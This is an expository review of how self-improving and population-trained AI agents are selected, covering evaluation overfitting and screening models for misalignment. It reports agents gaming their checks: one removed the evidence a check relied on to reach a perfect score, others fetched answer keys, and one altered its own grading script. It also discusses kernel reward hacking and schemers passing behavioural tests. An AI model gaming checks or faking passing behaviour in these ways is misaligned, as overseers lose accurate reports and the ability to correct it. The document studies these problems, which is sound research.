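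The learners run at different speeds. For example, a learner that generates fewer answers per step takes more steps per hour. Comparing the learners' latest checkpoints would favour some just for having used more computing. *A Generalized Framework for Population Based Training* (Li, Dalibard and colleagues, 2019) dealt with a similar problem by letting learners compete only with those from recent generations. Xu and colleagues compare each learner with the latest checkpoints the others had produced by the same total running time.

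They also replace learners less readily than the original method does. Only the bottom quarter, two learners out of eight, is at risk, and the response depends on the gap to the best learner:

- If the gap exceeds both 5% of the best score and one standard deviation of the population's scores, the learner copies the weights of a strong one and a random half of its settings, and the system then alters some of the settings.
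- If the gap is smaller but still exceeds both 2% of the best score and a tenth of a standard deviation, the learner keeps its weights and only its settings change.
- Otherwise it continues unchanged.

The thresholds exist because the validation sets are small, with 55 to 512 tasks. The puzzle score uses two attempts at each of 229 puzzles. If a learner had a 77% chance of solving every puzzle, its score would have a standard error of about 2 points, and the best and worst of eight equally good learners would differ by about 5.6 points on average. The threshold for replacement at that level is only 3.9 points. The real noise is smaller, because learners nearly always solve some puzzles and nearly always fail others, but some replacements probably still happen by chance. Replacing a learner with an equally good one loses little accuracy, but it reduces variety.

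The gains were real, since the population's average was also higher on all four benchmarks in separate test tasks that played no part in the copying. The table gives the percentage of test tasks completed, averaged over the last fifth of training, for the three benchmarks with detailed figures. The "chosen" learner is the one with the highest validation score.

| Test set | Independent, average | Population, average | Independent, chosen | Population, chosen |
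|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enigmata | 75.4 | 77.6 | 78.0 | 78.1 |
| Nemotron | 49.3 | 60.6 | 56.8 | 62.0 |
| AppWorld, normal | 77.0 | 84.7 | 78.5 | 86.9 |
| AppWorld, challenge | 56.8 | 63.2 | 68.4 | 64.2 |

The averages overstate the benefit to a developer who will release only one model. The chosen learner did much better than the chosen independent run on Nemotron and the normal AppWorld tasks, but it had almost no advantage on Enigmata and was about 4 points worse on the harder AppWorld tasks. Most of these comparisons use only one population per benchmark, although a second population on Nemotron gave a similar average of 59.8%.

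The strongest evidence for selection comes from a test with poor starting settings, including a learning rate twice the tuned value. On the puzzles, the independent runs improved at first, then got worse, and averaged 40.9%. A population that copied weights but never changed its settings averaged 70.1%. One that also changed its settings reached 76.4%, close to the 77.6% reached from good starting settings.

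Copying without changing the settings helped so much because it let failing learners restart from ones that were still improving. Noise in the validation scores matters little when some learners are tens of points behind. Even with good starting settings, copying alone raised the average score on the puzzles from 75.4% to 77.7%.

Xu and colleagues also checked whether the population had only found better settings. They combined its final settings on Nemotron into one fixed set and used it to train eight new independent runs. These did better than the original independent runs but worse than the population. The test doesn't show how much came from changing the settings during training, because a fixed set can't reproduce a schedule. In the puzzle experiment, the learning rate rose early and fell later, which suggests that the population avoided the immediate decay seen on ImageNet. It is unknown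 whether the population would keep its lead in much longer training, and the robot experiments are a reason for caution.

The learners also became more alike. With a larger model on Nemotron, the standard deviation of their test scores was 0.6 points, compared with 3.4 for independent runs. This similarity is an advantage if every learner is good. But if the leading one has a fault that the score did not reflect, the developer has less choice, because learners that share recent ancestors are likely to share the fault.

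Xu and colleagues measured only task success, not whether the selected models were more or less honest, more likely to exploit errors in the checking program, or more willing to take harmful actions. The separate test tasks can't reveal exploitation of the checker because the same kind of program scores them, so a trick that raises the validation score will usually raise the test score too.

The original puzzle data allowed such tricks. In two number games, the checker accepted arithmetic operations that the rules forbade. In a sliding-tile game, always answering "no solution" earned about half the marks, because about half the boards were unsolvable. Xu and colleagues fixed these errors before the main experiments. This made the accuracy figures more trustworthy but also removed a chance to see how copying spreads an exploit. Under their rules, other learners would copy the weights of a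 learner that gained enough from a trick, and 66 hours of training would leave plenty of time for its copies to take over.

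## Choosing which self-modifying agents to build on

In population-based training, a strong learner passes on its weights and settings, and a fixed rule makes the changes. Some coding agents instead make the changes themselves, by rewriting the software around their own language model. The parent's quality then affects the child in two ways, because the child starts from the parent's code and the parent writes the changes to it.

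In each cycle of the search, the system picks a parent from an archive of agents, and the parent writes a modified copy of itself. The system then scores this child on a set of programming tasks and adds it to the archive. The language model's weights stay the same, so the changes that spread are new tools and working methods, such as making several attempts at a task and keeping the best.

The benchmark score measures how well an agent solves programming tasks now, but a developer choosing which agent to build on needs to know how good its descendants will be.

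### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In 2003, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are not feasible for real software, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces them with tests. The system starts with one simple agent that can run commands and edit files, and produces 80 modified agents.

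An agent's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

1 / (1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n),

where a is its score as a fraction and n is its number of working children. An agent that scores 50% and has four children gets a weight of 0.10. An agent that scores 30% and has no children gets 0.12, so the system is slightly more likely to choose the weaker one. The archive keeps every child that can still edit code, which was about half of them. Successive Halving stops low scorers for good, but here a low score only makes an agent less likely to be chosen.

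Weaker agents are worth keeping because a change can lower the score at first and still lead to something better. The best agent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from open-source software projects, had two ancestors that each scored lower than their parents. A filter that discarded every child worse than its parent would have ended that lineage at the first of the two.

The table compares ways of choosing the parent. Polyglot is a set of programming exercises in several languages.

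| Parent | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting agent) | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Any agent in the archive, by weight | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always the top scorer | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Always the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

Three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so its lead over always choosing the top scorer is probably not luck. The SWE-bench comparison, where one run cost about $22,000, is less certain because Zhang and colleagues report repeated runs only for Polyglot.

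### A perfect score without a solution

In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues used the system to fix a fault in how agents used their tools, and scored each agent with an automatic check. One agent reached the maximum score of 2.0 after only two modifications, but the fault was still there. The agent had removed evidence that the check relied on. Another agent, which had made real progress on the fault, scored 1.67.

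A system that always built on the top scorer would have chosen the wrong agent. An archive limits the damage by keeping the honest agent available, but it also keeps the dishonest one, whose score makes it likely to be chosen as a parent. This kind of cheating was more common when the agents could see the checking code, but it still occurred when the researchers hid that code during self-modification.

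### Judging an agent by its descendants

Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2025), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, argue that an agent's own score is the wrong basis for choosing which agents to build on, even when the score is accurate. A high-scoring agent can have descendants that never improve, while a mediocre one can start a very successful lineage. They call this the metaproductivity–performance mismatch.

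Their alternative is to judge an agent by its clade, which is the agent together with all its descendants. If the developer can identify the best agent at the end of the search, an agent's clade metaproductivity (CMP) is

CMP(a) = E[max U(a′)],

where U is an agent's true success rate and the maximum covers every agent a′ in the clade when the budget runs out. It is an expected value because most of those descendants do not exist yet. In the general definition, the agent that the developer would actually pick takes the place of the best one.

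Wang and colleagues proved that a system that knew the true CMP could make the same choices as a Gödel machine. The proof assumes that only the final agent matters, that tests are repeatable and that every modification costs the same. In practice CMP is unknown, so they estimate it as

estimated CMP = S / (S + F),

where S and F are the numbers of tests that the clade has passed and failed so far. This is an average, although the definition uses a maximum. To bring the two closer, the system gives more tests to agents that do well, which increases their share of the average.

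The system could simply choose the agent with the highest estimate, but it would then neglect lineages that had a few unlucky tests. It uses Thompson sampling instead. For each agent, it draws a random number from the distribution

Beta(τ(1 + S), τ(1 + F)),

which lies between 0 and 1, centres close to S / (S + F) and gets narrower as tests accumulate. The agent with the highest draw becomes the parent. A lineage with few tests has a wide distribution, so it sometimes wins and gets another chance. The factor τ is the total budget divided by the remaining budget. It starts at 1 and grows, so the choice settles on the leading lineages towards the end.

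The system also uses Thompson sampling to decide which agent to test next, but bases this decision on each agent's own results. It tests an agent on one task at a time, so it can abandon an agent after a few failures. It adds agents slowly, reaching about 16 after 100 tests and 55 after 800. The final choice is also based on each agent's own results, since the developer will use that agent and not its descendants.

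Suppose the system is choosing between two parents with these records:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Own tests passed | 14 of 20 (70%) | 9 of 20 (45%) |
| Descendants' tests passed | 24 of 60 (40%) | 39 of 60 (65%) |
| Clade total | 38 of 80 (47.5%) | 48 of 80 (60%) |

A rule that builds on the top scorer would choose A. The Darwin Gödel Machine would choose A about 70% of the time if both agents had the same number of children. The Huxley-Gödel Machine would choose B about 94% of the time at the start of the budget and, if the records were unchanged, about 99% halfway through.

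### How well the estimate predicts lineage success

Wang and colleagues compared their system with the Darwin Gödel Machine and the Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA), which always modifies the best scorer so far. After each search, they measured an agent's lineage success as the highest score among its descendants, then correlated this with the score the method had used to guide its choices.

The corrected clade estimate excludes the agent's own tests and the whole branch containing its best descendant, because the best descendant's tests would otherwise count in both the prediction and the outcome. The correlation therefore shows how well an agent's other branches predict its best one. The weighted columns give more weight to agents whose estimates are based on more tests.

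| Guidance score | SWE-bench, weighted | Polyglot, weighted | SWE-bench, unweighted | Polyglot, unweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SICA: own score | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine: own score | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine: clade estimate | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.87 |

An agent's own score only weakly predicts the success of its lineage. The clade estimate did better in every column, although on SWE-bench its lead over SICA shrinks to 0.07 if every agent counts equally. The agents also provide less evidence than they would if their outcomes were independent, because all the ancestors of the best agent in a search share the same best descendant. Each correlation comes from that method's own search, so the three methods were evaluated on different sets of agents.

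The next table gives the accuracy of the final agents on subsets of about 60 tasks and the compute each search used for 800 tests.

| Method | SWE-bench accuracy | CPU-hours | Polyglot accuracy | CPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 40.0% | – | 20.3% | – |
| SICA | 50.0% | stopped early | 25.4% | 572 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 53.3% | 1,231 | 27.1% | 2,385 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 56.7% | 517 | 30.5% | 347 |

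The Huxley-Gödel Machine was the most accurate and used the least compute, but it solved only about two more tasks than the Darwin Gödel Machine on each benchmark. Some of the saving comes from running modifications and tests in parallel without waiting for a round to finish, as ASHA does for training runs, which is unrelated to lineages. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence for the whole system than for the clade estimate.

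A longer search, with 8,000 tests on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, raised accuracy from 53.2% to 61.4%. Accuracy also rose from 34.8% to 40.1% on 207 tasks from a related benchmark that the search had not used, so at least part of the improvement generalized.

### Where the lineage estimate can mislead

A new agent has no descendants, so its clade estimate is its own score, the measure that Wang and colleagues set out to replace. Thompson sampling still gives new agents a chance of being chosen. At the start of the budget, an untested agent's draw would beat agent B's about 40% of the time.

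New agents can also look better than they are. Agents usually finish easy tasks sooner, so when many tests run in parallel, successes are overrepresented among the first results. Wang and colleagues saw many agents succeed on their first ten tasks, but their success rates soon dropped, and there was little sign of the bias after 50 tests. The draw for an agent that had passed ten out of ten would beat agent B's more than 99% of the time.

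The formula also treats agent B's 80 tests as independent trials, but they come from a few agents that share much of their code. If each clade in the example has four agents with 20 tests each, and true success rates within a clade have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the chance that B's lineage is better falls from 94% to about 82%. A single excellent descendant raises the estimates for all its ancestors, even if it came from a lucky edit that they are unlikely to repeat. It also counts for more than its siblings because the system gives good agents more tests.

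The clade estimate still depends on the benchmark. If an agent finds a trick that raises its score, its descendants will usually inherit the trick and add more passed tests to the lineage's total. An inherited trick can therefore look like a reliable ability to improve. Testing on tasks outside the search, as in the held-out grading of the self-improving system AIDE², is a more direct safeguard.

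### The Mendel Gödel Machine

*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the clade estimate and Thompson sampling but gives the parent more information for writing its child. In the earlier systems, a parent typically works from the record of one failed task. Here it can also compare its attempts at two tasks, or its attempt at a task with that of an agent from another lineage.

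When the system compares agents from two lineages and only one solved the task, it modifies the one that failed, even if Thompson sampling had picked the one that succeeded. A useful technique can then spread to a lineage that did not discover it, so the search depends less on choosing the right lineage early.

The system also tests agents more often on tasks that some agent has already failed. These tests reveal more about weaknesses, but they probably make scores less comparable, because an agent created late in the search will at first face harder tasks than an early one did.

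Liu and colleagues ran both systems on Polyglot with the same language model, 200 tests and 24 modifications. They then tried the resulting agents on two benchmarks that the search had not used.

| Benchmark | Starting agent | Huxley-Gödel Machine | Mendel Gödel Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polyglot (used in the search) | 50.8% | 77.9% | 93.2% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 16.7% | 13.3% | 26.7% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 41.7% | 43.3% | 55.0% |

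The Huxley-Gödel Machine's agent gained 27 points on Polyglot and almost nothing on other benchmarks, so a lineage can do very well on the benchmark that guides the search without getting better at programming in general. The Mendel Gödel Machine's gains carried over better, but the test sets were small and there were few runs. A version without the cross-lineage comparison reached only 74.6% on Polyglot, slightly below the system it was meant to improve on.

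### Hyperagents

Coding is a special case because coding benchmarks test roughly the same skill an agent needs to modify itself. An agent that gets better at reviewing scientific papers does not necessarily get better at rewriting its own code. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) therefore divides each agent into a part that solves tasks and a part that writes modifications, and lets the agent rewrite both.

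After searches on paper review and robot control, they wanted to carry the best parents over to a new subject. They chose them by a growth score, which is the average over an agent's descendants of

(descendant's score − agent's score) × 0.6^d,

where d is the number of generations between them. They considered only agents with at least three descendants. If all the descendants in the earlier example were children, agent A would have a growth score of −0.18 and agent B +0.12. Growth rewards improvement, whereas the clade estimate also rewards simply being good. An agent that scores 80% and whose children all score 80% has a clade estimate of 80% but no growth.

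The new task was marking solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. In each of five runs, the modifying part stayed fixed and wrote up to 50 new versions of the task-solving part. The table gives the median gain in accuracy.

| Carried over from the earlier search | Gain |
|---|---|
| Neither part | 0.00 |
| Task-solving part only | 0.10 |
| Modifying part only | 0.62 |
| Both parts | 0.63 |

Almost all the benefit came from the modifying part, which the task score measures only indirectly. This is strong evidence that solving tasks and producing good descendants are different abilities. The size of the gain is harder to interpret, because the original agent scored zero for not giving its marks in the required format, and some of the improvement came from learning that format. The experiment also doesn't show that the growth score picks better parents than the ordinary score would.

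In their main experiments, Zhang and colleagues chose parents with a fixed rule similar to the Darwin Gödel Machine's. In a further test, they let agents rewrite the rule, starting from random choice. In all five runs, the agents soon added a bonus for parents with few children. The final agents scored 0.49 on average across paper review and robot control, compared with 0.43 for random choice and 0.53 for the fixed rule. The differences were not statistically significant. When agents can rewrite the rule, the search uses the newest agent's version to choose the next parents, so one bad rewrite can misdirect the whole search until a later agent corrects it.

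## Using one evaluation for both search and selection

The Huxley-Gödel Machine uses the same benchmark tasks to guide the search and to choose the final agent. AI research agents, which write and test machine-learning programs, often work the same way. An agent reads a program's validation score, writes a new program in response, and finally submits the one with the best score. This reuse is adaptive because each new candidate depends on earlier results from the same data.

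In one-off selection, the developer fixes all the candidates before scoring any of them. The top score is then too high because of the winner's curse, but the excess grows slowly with the number of candidates. Adaptive reuse can inflate the score much more, because the search can create new candidates that fit chance patterns in the evaluation dataset.

Suppose 1,000 models guess at random on the same 250 true-or-false questions. The best one scores about 60%. The search then makes a new model that answers by majority vote among all the models that scored above 50%. The new model scores about 88%, because the vote adds up the small advantages these models had by chance on these questions. It will still get only about half of any new questions right.

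*cua-speedrun* (2026) describes a real search that overfitted almost as badly. A coding agent looked for a way to predict a model's score on 107 computer-use tasks from its results on 32 of them. The researchers gave it the results of six models. They fitted each method to five models, tested it on the sixth, repeated this for every model, and told the agent the resulting error. Over 34 methods, this error fell from 2.43 percentage points to 0.01, while the error on a seventh model, whose results the agent never saw, rose from 3.90 to 4.00. There are about 10^27 ways to choose 32 tasks from 107, and the agent had only six scores to match. Testing on a left-out model is a standard precaution against overfitting, but it stops working when the agent can use the result to try again.

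### The validation–test gap in research agents

Many studies of research agents use MLE-bench, a set of past competitions from the website Kaggle. An agent earns a medal if its submission would have ranked high enough among the human entries. Toledo and colleagues (2025), cited in *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026), found that choosing each final submission by its test score instead of its validation score raised the medal rate by 9 to 13 percentage points. The agents had therefore often written a better program than the one they submitted.

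Adaptive overfitting is only one possible cause of this gap. A noisy validation score will sometimes lead to the wrong choice of program even in one-off selection, and choosing by test score benefits from lucky test results that no legitimate method could predict. The gap also doesn't include all of the harm, because bad scores may misdirect the search so that it never writes the best programs, and then no selection rule could choose them.

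AIRA2, the system Hambardzumyan and colleagues built, uses separate data for search and selection. It splits the labelled data once, at random, and lets the agents train on 80% of it. To guide the search, it scores their programs on another 10%, whose labels the agents can't see. It uses the last 10% only to choose the final submission. For comparison, the researchers ran a version in which the agents scored their own programs, on splits that could change from one program to the next. The table gives the average percentage of human competitors that each version outranked.

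| Scoring | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the agents themselves | 43.4 | 56.8 | 56.3 |
| On fixed, hidden data | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |

Performance stopped improving after the first day with self-scoring but kept rising with hidden scoring, even though the agents had given up a fifth of their training data. The paper's text reports gains of 13.0 points after 24 hours and 18.4 after 72, slightly lower than the table implies.

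Overfitting through long reuse seems to explain little of the difference. The advantage was already 16.5 points after three hours, when there had been little time for reuse. AIRA2 also did almost as well choosing the final program by the search scores, which had guided the whole run, as by scores on the untouched 10%. Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that the main problem was inconsistent scoring, which let weak programs survive because of a lucky split or a bug.

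In a competition to predict which of two chatbots a person would prefer, an agent stored the correct answers as words but set the scoring function to use the numbers 0, 1 and 2. Because of this bug, the function found no matches and returned a perfect error of 0.0 for any predictions. A search that relied on this score would never replace the program as its best.

AIRA2's protocol changed several things at once, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from avoiding such bugs, fixing the split, or preventing agents from gaming their own scores. After 24 hours, the submissions still scored about 4 points below the programs with the best test scores. Hambardzumyan and colleagues attribute this gap to noise but warn that true overfitting could become a problem as agents get more computing power.

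### Independent attempts can have a larger gap

*How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026) measured the gap between the submission with the best validation score and the one with the best test score, giving every method 24 hours. The gap was 6.8 percentile points for independent attempts that shared no information, but only 1.9 points for a single long session in which the agent could read its own validation scores throughout. This is the opposite of what we would expect if adaptive reuse were the main cause of the gap, because agents that never see earlier scores should then have the smallest one.

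This is probably because an agent in one session keeps using the same validation code, so its scores are comparable. In independent attempts, agents write their own validation code and may split the data differently, so some attempts score higher for reasons unrelated to quality.

Running several sessions at once caused a similar problem on a smaller set of 14 competitions. The table gives average percentiles.

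| Method | Submitted program | Best program by test score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One session | 66.5 | 69.3 | 2.8 |
| Three parallel sessions | 67.8 | 71.8 | 4.0 |
| Three sessions that exchange messages | 58.9 | 68.6 | 9.7 |

Three parallel sessions found somewhat better programs than one session did, but lost about half of that advantage when choosing among those programs. The differences between the first two rows are within the margin of error. The sessions that exchanged messages were clearly worse at choosing. Brilliantov and colleagues leave open the question of how to coordinate strong agents.

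### Answers from outside the split

Separate selection data cannot help if an agent can get the answers to every split elsewhere, because its program will then look equally good on all of them. Hambardzumyan and colleagues also ran AIRA2 on AIRS-Bench, a set of 20 machine-learning research tasks, where it beat the best recorded result on 11. When they read the code, they found that five of those 11 results relied on contaminated data or other unfair shortcuts. In a financial question-answering task, an agent downloaded the correct answers from a public repository and built a lookup table. It scored a perfect 1.0, while the best recorded result was 0.78.

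Newer benchmarks are designed to block this route. In *SINGULARITY-BENCH*, Zhou, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) cut off the agents' internet access so that the agents cannot fetch existing solutions. In one task, an agent trains a coding model, which the researchers then score on 73 problems the agent may use for validation and 100 it never sees.

### Why reuse often does little harm

Researchers have reused the same machine-learning benchmarks for years with less overfitting than theory allows. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) suggest that this is because successful strategies have short descriptions. If a strategy can be described to a competent researcher in a few words, it cannot contain much information about the chance features of one validation set.

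The argument starts with a single model, fixed in advance and tested on n examples. If each example gives a score between 0 and 1, the chance that the average is more than ε away from its true value is at most 2e^(−2nε²). Now suppose that a search could end with any of M models, and that the list of possibilities does not depend on the validation data. The chance that at least one of them has an error that large is at most M times as high. Setting this chance equal to δ and solving for ε gives

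ε = √(ln(2M/δ) / (2n)).

M can be very large without doing much harm, because only its logarithm matters.

Bertran and colleagues kept M small by telling the searching agent only whether each new model beat the best so far. They allowed 50 submissions and at most seven improvements. The first model always counts as an improvement, so the other six can fall among the remaining 49 submissions in about 14 million ways. With 5,000 validation examples and 95% confidence for the whole run, the bound is 2.4 percentage points for the first model and 4.7 for the seventh.

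In the voting example, the search also received only one yes-or-no answer per model, but the two answers were about equally likely. The 1,000 answers could form 2^1,000 patterns. With 250 questions, the formula gives an ε greater than 1, which is no guarantee.

On eight tasks, including census data, image recognition and language modelling, agents that received only yes-or-no feedback did at least as well on held-out data as agents that saw the full scores.

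Bertran and colleagues also tested directly whether the strategies could be described briefly. One agent searched with full scores. A second summarised each new best strategy in at most 32 tokens, usually by naming a network design, an optimizer and a few settings. A third received only this summary and the training data, and tried to reproduce the result. The third agent came within 5% of the original validation score, or beat it, in 38 of 41 cases. With a blank summary, it only matched the first model of the search, so the summaries contained useful information.

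As a contrast, the researchers gave agents the validation examples and told them to maximise the validation score by any means. In 38 of 102 cases, the validation score was more than 10% better than the held-out score. Reproduction from a 128-token summary failed in all 38 of these cases and in 6 of the other 64. The agents had trained on the validation examples, so this shows that the test detects blatant overfitting. Its 5% margin may cause it to miss the milder overfitting that comes from reading scores many times. A classifier with 94% accuracy could lose 4.7 points and still pass.

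The formal guarantee for summaries is also loose. For a 32-token summary drawn from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, with 5,000 validation examples, it allows an error of about 20 points either way. It also applies to the reproduced model, not the original. A language model may also have seen the validation data before the experiment began, and neither restriction would prevent that.

These results are compatible with the failure in *cua-speedrun*. Bertran and colleagues used at least 5,000 validation examples per task, whereas the coding agent in *cua-speedrun* had six models and received a precise error after every attempt. Many agent benchmarks are also small. With 60 tasks, about as many as in the main comparison of the Huxley-Gödel Machine, the yes-or-no bound after seven improvements would be 43 points instead of 4.7. Typical errors would be much smaller than this worst case, but a bound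 that large is of little use as a guarantee.

### AIDE² and reward hacking

A search can also produce agents that are better at exploiting scores, a more lasting problem than one inflated result. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues tested for this in AIDE², a system that rewrites its own research agent (*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, 2026).

Each research agent in AIDE² works on a set of tasks in machine learning, algorithm design and agent software. On each task, it uses a public score to improve a program until it has spent a fixed budget, then submits one program. The system scores the submission on private data. The research agent never sees these private scores, and their average is its grade. An outer agent reads the grades so far and rewrites the code of the best research agent. The system keeps the rewrite only if it earns a higher grade.

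In eight days, AIDE² tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven, which raised the grade from 0.703 to 0.778. A research agent that engineers had developed over two years scored 0.749. Two further runs accepted two and four rewrites.

Seven acceptances are weaker evidence of progress than they may seem. If all the agents were equally good and their grades differed only by luck, a rule that accepts every new record would still accept about four of 99 rewrites on average. Only about one of those would come after the 27th rewrite. AIDE² accepted five after that point, which is harder to explain by luck.

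Tests not used in the selection are more convincing. The table compares the starting agent, the agents from the 47th and 85th (final) rewrites, and the human-built agent. ALE-Bench consists of programming contests, and *FML-bench* (2026) of machine-learning research problems. Higher is better in every row except the last.

| Test | Start | Rewrite 47 | Rewrite 85 | Human-built |
|---|---|---|---|---|
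| ALE-Bench (contest performance) | 1,536 | 1,713 | 1,790 | 1,511 |
| MLE-bench (percentile) | 67.8 | 73.0 | 72.2 | 70.8 |
| WeatherBench 2 (gain in forecast skill) | 0.26 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.40 |
| FML-bench (improvement) | 15.0% | 19.7% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Reward hacking on 38 cases | 55% | 39% | 32% | 39% |

The reward-hacking test used kernels, small programs that carry out one operation on a graphics processor. AIDE² had not selected agents on this kind of work. Each agent tried to make kernels faster and could see only how fast they ran in isolation. Srikanth and colleagues then put the kernels into programs that train real networks. They counted it as reward hacking if a kernel appeared at least 2% faster in isolation but lost more than half of that speedup or crashed during training.

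By this measure, selection on a score made reward hacking less common. The percentages correspond to 21 cases for the starting agent, 12 for the final agent and 15 for the human-built one. The three-case difference between the final and human-built agents could easily be chance. The fall from 21 to 12 is less likely to be chance, although cases that share a training program are not fully independent.

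The measure counts a kernel even if the agent tuned it for the wrong conditions without intending to cheat, so part of the decline may reflect better engineering. An agent that never achieved an apparent speedup would have a rate of zero.

The cause of the decline is unknown. Whenever the final agent asks its language model for code, it warns the model that private data will decide the score and recommends robust solutions. This instruction may be responsible for the decline, but Srikanth and colleagues did not test the agent without it. The final agent also has a rule for penalising suspiciously high scores, but this rule never changed which program the agent chose in the held-out runs, so it cannot explain the decline.

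It is also uncertain whether the private grades were responsible. About a quarter of the rejected rewrites that received a grade had beaten the current best agent on public scores, so a system that used public scores for both search and selection might have built on them instead. But Srikanth and colleagues did not run such a system for comparison, and they measured reward hacking in only one lineage. The result is good evidence that selecting agents by score does not always lead to reward hacking, but it does not establish that private grading prevents it.

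The separation in AIDE² was also incomplete. The outer agent read the private grades before each rewrite, so the grades both guided its search and determined which rewrites were kept. One accepted agent changed how its own grade was calculated. A scoring script had been marking every test case as failed whenever one failed, and the agent added a patch to prevent this. The repair was sensible, but it may have raised the grade without improving the agent's research, and a less benign change could have been accepted the same way.

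Noise is a further risk. Srikanth and colleagues treat differences of 0.004 to 0.007 in the grade as normal variation between runs, and the seven accepted rewrites raised it by only about 0.011 each. A rewrite that wins by luck becomes the starting point for all later ones, and its inflated grade becomes the score they have to beat. The system can then reject real improvements and keep building on a change that did not help. Grading the current best agent again on new private tasks would reveal some of these errors, but running agents on tasks already uses more resources than any other part of the process.

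## Screening models for misaligned behaviour

AIDE² could grade its agents on private tasks because the quality of a program is measurable, but no private data set records whether a model is aligned. Developers can only observe how models behave in tests, discard the ones that misbehave, and hope that the rest are aligned. The models they keep will include both aligned models and misaligned ones that passed the tests.

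### How far a test improves the odds

In the earlier screening example, where 10% of models are aligned and the test is right 90% of the time about both kinds, half of the models that pass are aligned. Bayes' rule gives this directly:

odds after passing = odds before × (pass rate of aligned models / pass rate of misaligned models).

The odds before the test are 1 to 9. The test's likelihood ratio, which measures how well it separates the two kinds of model, is 0.9/0.1 = 9, so the odds after the test are 1 to 1. The table applies the formula to other cases. Its last column shows the average number of models the developer has to train to get one that passes.

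| Aligned before the test | Test | Likelihood ratio | Aligned among survivors | Models trained per survivor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% accurate | 9 | 50% | 5.6 |
| 10% | Two such tests with independent errors | 81 | 90% | 11.1 |
| 10% | Training makes every model pass | 1 | 10% | 1 |
| 1% | 90% accurate | 9 | 8% | 9.3 |
| 1% | Passes 90% of aligned and 45% of misaligned models | 2 | 2% | 2.2 |

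Several weak tests can together give strong evidence if their errors are independent. If an aligned model is twice as likely as a misaligned one to pass each of seven such tests, it is 128 times as likely to pass all seven, and keeping only the models that do would raise the aligned share from 1% to 56%. But tests of the same model rarely err independently, because a model that has learned to give reassuring answers may give them in all seven.

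### Attempts that fail together

The calculation also treats every new model as an independent draw. But a developer's methods have a lot in common, such as the type of network, the training data and the people who devised them, so they may well succeed or fail together.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that alignment is fairly easy and half of all methods work, and an 80% chance that it is hard and none do. The average success rate is 10%, and a model that passes at the first attempt has a 50% chance of being aligned. But a developer who keeps training until something passes will eventually get a passing model whether alignment is easy or hard. That model has a 90% chance of being aligned if alignment is easy and no chance if it is hard, so the overall chance that it is aligned is 18%.

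The number of models that fail before one passes is also evidence about whether that one is aligned. If five models fail and the sixth passes, the sixth has only about a 6% chance of being aligned, because five failures in a row are much more likely when alignment is hard. The developer may gain more from learning which methods don't work than from the one model that passed.

### Searches that learn from the test

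Developers who see a model fail usually don't pick the next method at random. They look at what went wrong and change something.

In the original example, 18 of every 100 models pass, 9 of them aligned, and 82 fail, 1 of them aligned. Suppose the developer adjusts the training data behind each failure and retrains, and half of the retrained models now pass without being any more aligned than before. On average, 9.5 aligned models and 49.5 misaligned ones then pass, so 16% of the passing models are aligned. If all the retrained models passed, the share would be 10%, the same as with training against the test.

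The harm from screening repeatedly with the same test depends on how much the developer learns from each failure. Five pass-or-fail verdicts contain at most five bits of information about the test, whereas training against the test adjusts every weight at every step. Ordinary validation scores are closer to verdicts than to training in this respect, which is probably one reason they remain fairly reliable when reused. A developer who reads the transcripts of a failed test learns far more than one bit, and can more easily fix the symptom without fixing the underlying misalignment.

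### When training against the test is better

A reply to the original example argued that training against a test can still be the better choice, because the final share of aligned models depends on the starting share as well as on the test. Suppose training on the test raises the starting share from 10% to 60% but makes the test useless. Then 60% of the models that pass are aligned, compared with 50% under screening, and the developer discards no models.

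Training might raise the starting share that much if it happens early, while the model is too weak to fake good behaviour, and if the values the model acquires at that stage last as it becomes more capable. Later in training, learning to pass may be easier than learning to be good. The idea that early training could instil lasting good values is a conjecture, as is the assumption that training would only teach models to pass. If the rest of the training objective favours the failing version of a misaligned model, a small penalty for failing may not move the model to the passing version, even when the two have nearly the same weights.

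A developer who can afford only one large training run may have to use the resulting model whether or not it passes the test. In that case, the share of candidates that are misaligned before screening matters more than the test's accuracy.

Some screening tests are worse than no test. If a test favours models that report few mistakes, it may pass misaligned models that never report any and fail models that are mostly aligned and honestly report the few they make. If misaligned models pass more often than aligned ones as a result, the test's likelihood ratio is below 1, and screening lowers the share of aligned models among those that remain.

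### Motives that produce passing behaviour

Tests of behaviour cannot separate two models that act the same way for different reasons. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, an essay from an AI safety research organisation, applies this to everything that decides which model a company ends up using, from training rewards to safety tests. It describes three families of motives that would do about equally well under such selection:

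- A fitness-seeker wants what selection rewards, or something close to it, such as a high score or being the model in use.
- A schemer has some other long-term goal and behaves well in order to gain influence and pursue it.
- A kludge is a patchwork of narrower drives that together produce the selected behaviour.

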